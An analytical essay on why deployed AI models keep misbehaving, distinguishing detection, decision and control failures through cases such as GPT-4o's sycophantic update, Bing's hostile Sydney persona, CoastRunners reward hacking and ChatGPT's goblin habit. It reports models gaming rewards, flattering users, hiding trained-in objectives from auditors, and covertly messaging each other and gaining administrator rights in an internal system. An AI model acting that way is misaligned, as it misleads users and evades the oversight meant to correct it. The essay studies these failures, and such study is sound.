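# Failure to detect and failure to control misbehavior in deployed AI models

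## Why released AI models keep misbehaving, and why the reason matters

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT give the public access to large language models, which produce text by predicting which words come next. Developers test these models before release and keep revising them afterwards, but released models still do things their developers do not want, sometimes for days and sometimes for years.

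In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and stoked their anger. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had run no launch test for this behavior, and that it began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

False statements have been a known problem for longer. On the day ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI (2022) warned that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and called the fault challenging to fix. Almost three years later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) still described it as "stubbornly hard to fully solve".

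OpenAI's tests missed the flattery. The company already knew about the false statements and had tried to train them out, but had only partly succeeded. Both faults reached users, but the flattery is evidence of a failure to detect misbehavior, while the false statements are evidence of a failure to control it. Understanding this difference takes some knowledge of how developers build and check a model.

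### How developers build, test and repair a model

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a developer feeds the model a huge body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The statements in this text aren't labeled true or false. OpenAI explains that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows rules, but no rule links a pet to its birthday, so a model that has to give one will give a plausible date. The text also contains a good deal of prejudice and error, and a model that imitates the text well will imitate those too.

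A pre-trained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. For the 2022 version of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained the model to imitate sample conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Trainers ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. Further training made the first model more likely to produce high-scoring replies.

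Reinforcement learning can train a model on any score, and by 2025 OpenAI was combining many. They measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it fit the Model Spec (the company's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it. Each score only approximates what the developer wants, so training can also reward unwanted conduct. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A model can learn it when people give higher marks to replies that please them. In a milder problem related to both, the 2022 version of ChatGPT became wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked comprehensive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,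 2025) attributes false statements to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the candidate model through fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff have long conversations with it, which they call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations focus on the harm a malicious user could do with the model, and red teams, whose job is to provoke bad behavior, also attack the most capable models. Finally, a small number of users try the new model in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. A developer can notice misbehavior at any of these points, before the wider public does, but may still launch the model. As of spring 2025, OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to block a release, and the tests that could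 block a release dealt mostly with malicious use.

A model gets its largest test from users after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT's 2022 launch post asked users to report problems that OpenAI did not know about, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in credits.

When a fault shows up in use, the quickest remedy is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A developer can also filter the outputs, and neither fix changes the model's weights. Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version was free of the fault, or nearly so. GPT‑4o's previous version had little of the flattery, and OpenAI restored it in about a day. But every version of ChatGPT has made false statements, so OpenAI had to look for a remedy for those in training. Training removes a misbehavior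 only if the developer has a reward that separates wanted from unwanted conduct, and in 2022 OpenAI said it had no such reward for truth.

Developers notice misbehavior mostly in testing and in use, and remove it mostly in training. They can be good at noticing it but bad at removing it, or the reverse.

### Misbehavior and mere lack of ability

Misbehavior is conduct that a model's developer does not want and that a lack of ability alone does not explain. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2023) makes the same distinction in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*. He calls a system misaligned when it does not pursue the goals its designers want it to pursue, and alignment is the work of building systems that do. A crude chess program that loses to mediocre opponents is not misaligned, because its goal is to win, as its designer wanted, and it merely plays badly.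 Following Daniel Dennett, Dung holds that a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does.

He gives three reasons to think a bad output can come from misalignment rather than a lack of capability, and they work well enough as tests.

One test is to ask whether the desired behavior is any harder than what the system already does. A program that writes fluent essays should have no trouble leaving out a racist remark, since many people who could not write those essays can easily avoid such remarks. This is the most intuitive test and probably the loosest, because it measures difficulty by what is hard for people, and the same things may not be hard for a network trained on text.

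Another way to tell whether misbehavior comes from a lack of ability is to look at weaker systems, which sometimes behave better. A larger model picks up subtler patterns in its training text, including racist stereotypes, and may give a worse answer than a smaller model that never learned the pattern. If extra ability produces the bad behavior, lack of ability can't be the cause. OpenAI gives a similar example for false statements. Asked a question in Māori, a small model with no Māori can simply answer that it doesn't know, whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example also shows why made-up facts count as misbehavior. A chatbot that lacks someone's birthday has a shortfall of ability, but confidently stating an invented birthday is misbehavior because the model could have declined to answer. OpenAI maintains that matching confidence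 to the odds of being right takes much less computation than being right.

Changing the prompt can also bring out the wanted behavior. GPT‑3, ChatGPT's predecessor, did better on reasoning problems when users told it to think step by step, and OpenAI said the first ChatGPT could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was rephrased slightly. In these cases the model already had the ability. But changing the prompt is easy to misapply as a test of ability. In a demonstration that MIT Technology Review (2022) described, John Schulman of OpenAI got ChatGPT to write about the image generator DALL‑E, and it wrongly called DALL‑E a GAN, a different type of generator. Schulman then typed that he had read it was a diffusion model, and ChatGPT got it right on the fourth try. Because he had supplied the answer, a model that agreed with whatever its user said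 would also have got it right.

Dung concedes that weak ability and a wrong goal are sometimes hard to separate. When a model fails to apply what it learned from human feedback to new situations, both contribute to its bad outputs, and more ability may fix them. He is less willing to accept the objection that ChatGPT is aligned because it does what OpenAI trained it to do, which is to earn good ratings. He replies that OpenAI used ratings as a means to get helpful, harmless and honest text, and that a system that aims at something close to that is still misaligned to a degree.

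### The boat and the chatbot

Both main examples in Dung's October 2023 paper are now historical. The older one dates from 2016, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting ahead, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). This is a clear case of reward hacking, and it easily passes Dung's tests, because steering round the course is simpler than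 finding the loop, and a weaker agent would have missed the loop and raced.

His other example is ChatGPT in January 2023, which kept answering that 47 is larger than 64. Users could make it produce racist, antisemitic and homophobic statements, or instructions for a Molotov cocktail, by having it play pretend. OpenAI had used RLHF to prevent such outputs.

From these cases Dung draws a list of features. Misalignment does not depend on one method of training, since it turned up in GPT‑3, which learned from text prediction alone, in ChatGPT, which had RLHF on top, and in an agent that learned from a game score. It tends to make a system less useful. Some degree of it is the default result of machine learning, and developers get rid of it, if they do, by long trial and error. It can also be hard to predict, hard to detect and hard to remedy, and on this basis he expects more capable systems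 to be harder to align. Predicting, detecting and remedying are separate matters, however, and his examples come out differently on them. (The entry on remedying the boat's fault rests on OpenAI's own suggestion in 2016.)

| | CoastRunners agent, 2016 | ChatGPT, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the fault | OpenAI foresaw neither that the agent would go wrong nor how | OpenAI knew the general risks from GPT‑3, but not which prompts would bring out which outputs |
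| Detecting it | Trivial: the boat went in circles | Easy for the developer, harder for a casual user |
| Remedying it | A very small amount of human feedback might have been enough | False and offensive outputs remained after RLHF |

Dung has to alter the boat example to make the fault hard to detect. If the targets had been placed elsewhere, the highest-scoring route might have included finishing the race, but more slowly than the agent could have, and an onlooker would have taken it for a mediocre racer. This hypothetical case illustrates well how misbehavior can pass for lack of ability. Neither of his real examples is a clear case of a developer releasing a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The boat agent was never released to customers, and OpenAI said on the day it released ChatGPT that the model gave false answers. The false answers persisted even though OpenAI had reasons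 to fix ChatGPT's behavior, since a more truthful model would have had more commercial uses and offensive outputs put the company's reputation at risk. So in 2023, Dung had better evidence that misalignment is hard to fix than that it is hard to detect.

Many faults from that period have since faded. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings about the behavior of language models and retested them on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For 22 of the findings, a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger, including praise that follows the user's own preference. In 2023, 55 percent of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake; recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do. Queen and Zou describe the vanished faults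 as mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, and the lasting ones as mostly matters of preference and judgment. This is roughly what one would expect if greater capability fixed failures of capability but not misbehavior. The fit is loose, since six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had also expired. The analysis is also a blog post without peer review, as UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* points out.

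Neither of the faults described earlier has gone away. In late October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT‑6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of the company's measures than the version from three weeks earlier, though fewer than the August model. Other developers have the same problem. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact asked five chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, and TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right. The wrong answers sounded just as confident as the right ones. In September, for example, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister weeks after he had left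 office.

Developers face commercial pressure to fix misbehavior that could lose them customers, revenue or reputation. For example, a chatbot that gives false answers is useful for fewer things, and one that embarrasses its maker can drive customers away. When a fault persists despite this pressure, perhaps nobody knows how to remove it, which would suggest that alignment is hard. But the pressure applies only to faults that someone has noticed, so a fault may also persist because nobody looked for it. Commercial pressure may even favor keeping a fault that users enjoy, as those who tried the flattering GPT‑4o before its release apparently did.

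## Detection failure, control failure and the cases between them

How long a misbehavior lasts means little unless we know why it lasted. A misbehavior persists if it remains in a model or its successors after release. A detection failure occurs when a misbehavior persists because the people able to act did not know about it. A control failure occurs when it persists even though the developer knew about it and seriously tried to remove it. By these definitions, GPT‑4o's flattery was largely a detection failure, and ChatGPT's false statements are a control failure.

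The people able to act are those who can retrain the model, delay its launch or withdraw it. A user insulted by a chatbot notices the insult but cannot do any of these things. In a serious attempt, the developer changes the model, its training data or its rewards, spends enough on the work to have a real chance of success, and then checks whether the behavior has stopped. Publishing a warning that the model sometimes makes things up does not count as a serious attempt.

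Control here means the ability to remove a behavior from a model, though AI safety researchers often use the word for containment, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it misbehaves. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a case that shows the difference. For over two months, models at OpenAI exploited an internal software management system, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator rights. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the models' access, patched the holes and continued training, and within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. The patches were an attempt at containment that closed one route but left the models just as inclined to look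 for another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "control problem" uses "control" in a third, wider sense. Following Bostrom, Dung defines it as the problem of making powerful AIs behave well by their designers' standards, whatever the means. Alignment would solve it, because a system that shares its designers' goals doesn't need to be forced. Coercion might also solve it, just as a person with enough leverage can make someone who disagrees comply.

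### From first appearance to lasting removal

Several things have to happen, in order, before a misbehavior is gone for good:

1. The misbehavior exists in a model.
2. Someone notices it.
3. The people who can act accept that it is real and worth fixing.
4. They make a serious attempt to remove it.
5. The attempt works.
6. The misbehavior stays away, in this model and in later ones.

The process can stop at any point. A detection failure occurs when nobody notices the misbehavior, or when those who notice can't tell anyone with power over the model. A control failure occurs when the developer tries to remove the behavior but it persists or later returns.

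The remaining cases are decision failures, in which misbehavior persists because people who could act knew about it and did not seriously try to remove it. They may have tolerated it, thought it too rare to matter, or put off fixing it, for example until after a launch. To outsiders, a decision failure can look like ignorance, because the developer takes no visible action, or like inability, because the misbehavior continues after the developer has admitted to it.

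### Bing Chat and the question of who knew

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology and built into its search engine, Bing. Users soon found that the chatbot could turn hostile, and the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation in which it called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it. After a week, Microsoft reported a 77 percent approval rate from users and conceded that users could provoke Bing into replies outside its "designed tone".

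Testers had met the same hostility before the launch. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed", Fortune (2023) reported. When asked how to give feedback, the bot called itself "perfect and superior", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) found that the thread showed all the misbehavior users met in February, including arguing and gaslighting. Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, by the journalist Louise Matsakis (2023), reports that the forum's customer service representative did not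 understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

So testers knew about the behavior and had told Microsoft, but it is less clear whether anyone who could have delayed the launch knew. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, said that nobody had complained of such behavior in a year of running Sydney in several markets. According to Matsakis, he later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have overlooked a few complaints. If his account is complete, Bing Chat was a detection failure with an unusually simple cause: the complaint was on Microsoft's own website for more than two months without reaching the people in charge.

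If Bloomberg's account is right, the case was a control failure instead. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning the models to fix aggressive replies that dated back to November. But in the statement Bloomberg quotes, Microsoft said only that it had learned from its earlier tests and was still tuning its techniques, not that anyone had worked on the hostility before the launch.

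Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, gave Roose a different account. He said Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 that some OpenAI employees believed contained an early GPT‑4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies that was meant to review new models before release. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, and the early version of Roose's article that the NZ Herald ran still includes that denial. In the updated version, which the blogger JL (2024) reposted, Microsoft retracts the denial and says that Bing had run a small test with an early version of what became GPT‑4, and that the board had not reviewed the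 test beforehand but approved it later.

Microsoft's reversal confirms the test and the missing review, but not what the board knew about Bing's conduct. It also doesn't establish that the forum complaint involved GPT‑4, since Microsoft had been testing chat features based on earlier models in India since late 2020. *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, TheWrap's summary of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI gave a further warning closer to the launch, urging Microsoft in early 2023 to slow down, and that Microsoft went ahead.

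The launch is best labeled a decision failure, though not with certainty. OpenAI, which built the underlying model, warned Microsoft, and Microsoft released the chatbot anyway. Parakhin's team may well have been unaware of the forum posts, because one part of an organization can know something that another part doesn't. OpenAI had this problem too. The New Yorker, as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, reported that chief executive Sam Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the unreviewed release in India. After the meeting, an employee pulled one board member aside and asked whether she knew about it. A claim that "Microsoft knew" or "OpenAI knew" is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies which person, or at least which department, knew.

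### Two tests

Two questions help sort cases like this one. Would the misbehavior have ended if the developer had known about it on the first day? Once the developer did know, how long did the misbehavior survive a serious attempt to remove it?

A failure is purely one of detection if knowing about it on the first day would have been enough to end it. One usually has to infer this from what happened after the discovery. GPT‑4o's failure was clearly of this kind, because going back to the older version was enough to fix it. ChatGPT's false statements clearly are not, since OpenAI knew about them on launch day and they still occur. Bing Chat's failure probably wasn't either, because OpenAI's warning before the launch did not prevent it.

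A "no" does not yet prove a control failure, because the developer may have known about the misbehavior and done nothing. The two cases can be distinguished by how long the misbehavior continued after the developer started trying to fix it. Bing's hostility lasted about three months, counting from the forum post of November 2022. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* reports that Microsoft limited users to five chats per session and fifty per day within weeks of the February launch, which is the first countermeasure that outsiders can date. Before then, Microsoft either didn't know about the hostility or hadn't decided what to do, so those months are not evidence that the fault was hard to fix.

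No natural cutoff separates a slow repair from a control failure. A fault that takes a week to fix is under control, while one that persists through several generations of models despite steady work is a control failure. For cases in between, it is probably best to report how long the repair has taken without classifying it. The same fault can also involve more than one kind of failure, for example if it goes unnoticed for a year and attempts to fix it then fail for two more.

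### Knowing the kind and spotting the instance

A developer can know that a model does a certain thing (detection of the kind) without being able to tell whether the model is doing it in a given output (detection of the instance). OpenAI has known since 2022 that ChatGPT invents facts, but an invented birthday looks exactly like a real one, so a reader has to check it against another source.

A developer may be unable to train out a fault it has known about for years if it can't spot individual instances of it, because the reward used in training has to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. This is still a control failure, since the developer knew of the misbehavior and tried to remove it, but better detection might fix it.

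Dung makes a similar distinction about prediction. A "general misalignment surprise" occurs when nobody expected a system to be misaligned at all, and a "specific misalignment surprise" occurs when nobody expected the particular form of misalignment. He argues that ChatGPT's offensive outputs were a specific surprise because OpenAI could otherwise have fixed them in advance. This assumes that a developer can fix whatever it can foresee. That is plausible for a single prompt, which the developer can add to the training data, but much less plausible for the model's general tendency to produce offensive outputs, since people found many ways to elicit them.

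### Removal, suppression and the price of a fix

A misbehavior has been suppressed rather than removed if it stops where the developer trains against it or tests for it but continues elsewhere. Rogero cites an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which human-feedback training stopped misconduct in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

Fixes that leave the faulty model unchanged can be sensible ways to protect users, but they don't show that the developer can train the behavior out. A rollback to an earlier version helps users at once but leaves open whether training could have removed the fault from the newer one. An output filter works only if software can recognize the bad replies, so it is fairly good against slurs and nearly useless against invented birthdays. Microsoft took the cruder step of limiting the length of Bing chats to keep the bot from getting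 confused in long conversations, and later raised the limit slightly.

Withdrawing a model always stops its misbehavior. Matsakis recalls that Microsoft took a chatbot off Twitter in 2016 after less than 24 hours because it had started using racist slurs, and that Meta later took down a bot trained on scientific papers after it produced, among other things, a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. A less drastic remedy for false statements, making the model answer "I don't know" to every question, would prevent invented facts but make the model useless. So when a developer says that it could not remove a misbehavior, this can only mean that it could not do so while keeping the product useful. If the developer had a remedy with acceptable drawbacks but rejected it to avoid expense, delay or the loss of users, the failure was in its decision.

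Controlling the fault would probably have delayed Bing Chat's wide release. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued in February 2023 that no company can build the perfect product in a lab, and said, "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark critically. Mehdi had a point, because a lab can't easily test for a use that nobody there has thought of. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that Microsoft admitted that month that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing for "social entertainment". But his argument justifies a wide release only for finding faults that a smaller trial would miss, and the users in India had already found this one.

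Outsiders rarely learn what a fix would have required, so the hardest thing to tell from public evidence is often whether a developer was unable to fix a problem or unwilling to.

### Why persistence alone cannot tell the failures apart

Suppose a developer's models have a large number of misbehaviors at release, and someone counts how many remain a year later. Let d be the chance that people able to act notice a given misbehavior within the year. Let a be the chance that their noticing it leads to a serious attempt to remove it, and r the chance that such an attempt removes it for good. A misbehavior disappears only if all three things happen, so

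share persisting = 1 − d·a·r

If a developer notices half of the misbehaviors and fixes every one it notices, then d = 0.5, a = 1 and r = 1, and 50 percent persist. The same share persists for a second developer that notices everything and always tries to fix it but succeeds only half the time (d = 1, a = 1, r = 0.5), and for a third that notices everything and can fix everything but tries only half the time (d = 1, a = 0.5, r = 1). Better tests would solve the problem only for the first developer.

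To tell these companies apart, one has to split the total by cause:

1 − d·a·r = (1 − d) + d(1 − a) + d·a(1 − r)

The terms on the right are the shares due to detection failure, decision failure and control failure, in that order. Take 100 misbehaviors with d = 0.8, a = 0.75 and r = 0.5. The developer misses 20 of them, notices another 20 but leaves them alone, and tries to remove the remaining 60 but succeeds with only 30, so 70 persist. Perfect detection would reduce that number only to 62.5, because the developer would still ignore a quarter of what it noticed and fail at half of what it tried. Perfect repair, with detection unchanged, would reduce it to 40.

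The formula is a simplified tally. It has no term for misbehavior that disappears without anyone working on it, as may happen when a developer changes its training for unrelated reasons. It also treats r as fixed, though a developer can measure r only on the faults it has noticed and tried to repair. If the undetected faults are also harder to repair, r will fall as d rises, and the 62.5 in the example is too optimistic.

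### The goblins in ChatGPT

Applying this to a real fault requires knowing when it began, when the developer noticed it and when repairs started. Developers seldom publish all of this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) comes close, for a fault that did little harm. Starting with GPT‑5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that one user was told ovens are "filthy little goblins". The habit is a borderline case of misbehavior, but it counts because OpenAI did not want it and a model that writes fluent prose can easily avoid it.

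OpenAI's tests did not detect that GPT‑5.1 overused the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In November 2025, after the model's launch, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and that of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Unlike false statements, which are a well-known problem but hard to spot individually, mentions of goblins are easy to find with a word search. But a single mention looks harmless, and the pattern was missed because nobody had thought to count them.

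OpenAI writes that the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time, and it mentions no fix until the following March. By then GPT‑5.4 had brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy replies made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest.

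OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, immediately stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. This explained the goblins in Nerdy replies but not elsewhere. OpenAI's training records showed that as creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

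OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward favored playful replies, some of which happened to contain goblins, so the model produced more of them. OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs as examples in supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate sample replies, and this made the habit stronger and spread it beyond the Nerdy setting. The fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

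In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature references in GPT‑5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT‑5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT‑5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI responded by instructing the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. The instruction suppresses the behavior, and OpenAI was open about this. Its post includes a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

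| Period | Dates | Length | Why the goblins persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | Unknown start to November 2025 | A few weeks at most, if they began with GPT‑5.1 | Nobody was counting creature words |
| Noticed, cause unknown | November 2025 to about mid-March 2026 | About four months | OpenAI thought the habit minor, and looked for the cause only after GPT‑5.4 |
| Under repair | Mid-March to at least April 29, 2026, the date of OpenAI's post | At least six weeks | GPT‑5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause |

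This was not mainly a detection failure, because OpenAI knew about the goblins early and they persisted anyway. For the longest period, OpenAI knew of the habit but not its cause. Most of that period looks like a decision failure, though a forgivable one given how little was at stake. OpenAI reports no search for the cause between November and the release of GPT‑5.4, and when it did compare outputs, the answer was plain. By then, however, the pattern had become much more specific and easier to reproduce, so a search in November might have found nothing. If OpenAI could not have found the cause, and could not fix the habit without understanding it, those months would be a control failure.

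The delay also made the repair harder. If OpenAI had found the cause before GPT‑5.5 started training, it could have removed the reward and cleaned the data first. Instead, the habit got into another model, and OpenAI had to use an instruction to suppress it. The March repairs can only be tested on a model trained entirely after them, and OpenAI's post gives no figures for such a model.

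## Misbehavior that lasted because tests missed it

The goblins were mostly a nuisance. The flattery in GPT‑4o's April 2025 update was more serious because, according to OpenAI, it could encourage emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. None of OpenAI's pre-launch checks stopped it.

### How the GPT‑4o update reached users

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into an update. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which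 had limited sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose which version of the update to release. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The version that stood out in A/B tests was one OpenAI came to call HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

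Flattery doesn't lower a model's score in this kind of A/B test, since users tend to like flattering replies and return for more. The thumbs-up reward used in training also measured whether users liked the replies, so it didn't penalize flattery either. None of OpenAI's fixed question sets measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

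According to OpenAI, some human testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some worried more about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

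OpenAI launched HH anyway, because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI watched the early signals for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday, April 28, it began rolling back the update.

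### A missing test and an overruled warning

The missing evaluation was a detection failure, because without it nobody who could stop the launch knew how much more the new version flattered users than the old one did. But the case is weak evidence that sycophancy is hard to detect. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time and had instructed models to avoid it in its Model Spec. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on a test, and Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI could have had a test by April 2025 if it had prioritized the work more.

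Overruling the testers was a decision failure. OpenAI says that it weighed their impressions against the good test results and made "the wrong call". Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, considered this the biggest mistake. In OpenAI's defense, a feeling that something is off is a weak reason to hold back an update that does well on every measure, and a company that waited until no tester had doubts would release very little. That defense is weaker if the testers had already named the fault, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The two failures were connected, because a sycophancy score would have given the testers a number to weigh against the A/B results.

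The rollback fixed less than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI did not want to return to an older version, which would have been worse at math, science and coding. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders had also received a stream of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked staff to look into it.

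HH's extra flattery therefore lasted only days and ended when OpenAI withdrew the update. GG's milder flattery lasted longer. After April, its persistence was at least partly a decision failure, because OpenAI knew about the flattery and kept the version for its other strengths. Neither outcome shows whether OpenAI could have trained sycophancy out of GPT‑4o. GPT‑5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less, but later models still showed some sycophancy.

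After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with deception, false statements or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for users who would give direct feedback. These changes make a repeat of the GPT‑4o failure less likely, but sycophancy was a known risk that could already be tested for. Tests can also miss misbehavior that nobody has thought of, that appears only in real use, that is very rare, or that a model avoids when it recognizes a test.

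### Faults that nobody has thought to test for

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, it did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

An alignment audit tries to avoid this problem by searching a model for unwanted tendencies without relying on a fixed list. But it is hard to tell how well an audit works, because nobody knows what it should have found. In 2025 Anthropic proposed measuring this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a fault into a model and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it. In the original game, Anthropic gave the model a hidden objective, trained it to keep the objective secret, and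 had teams of human researchers search for it.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same game with AI auditors, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single AI auditor found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts and tended to stick to its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had planted in test models, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

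*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version of the game. It includes 56 models made from Meta's Llama 3.3, each given one of 14 planted behaviors and trained not to confess to it. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access and ten guesses per run named the right behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the model being tested to continue, raised the rate to 58 percent.

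Detection rates varied widely by behavior. Flattery and self-promotion showed up in ordinary replies, and the investigator found them reliably. It also identified a behavior concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17. When given summaries from Petri, an auditing program that holds longer conversations, it found the deference in 41 runs but the animal welfare behavior in only 37. These results suggest an open-ended audit would probably have caught HH's lavish praise but could easily have missed a less obvious tendency to agree.

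Success also depended on how a model had acquired its behavior. Models that learned it from documents describing the behavior were the easiest to audit. The best tool helped much less with models that learned it from sample conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers had also penalized the models for confessing. Faults in commercial models probably resemble the harder cases more, because developers train those models with conversations and rewards and seldom with descriptions of how they misbehave.

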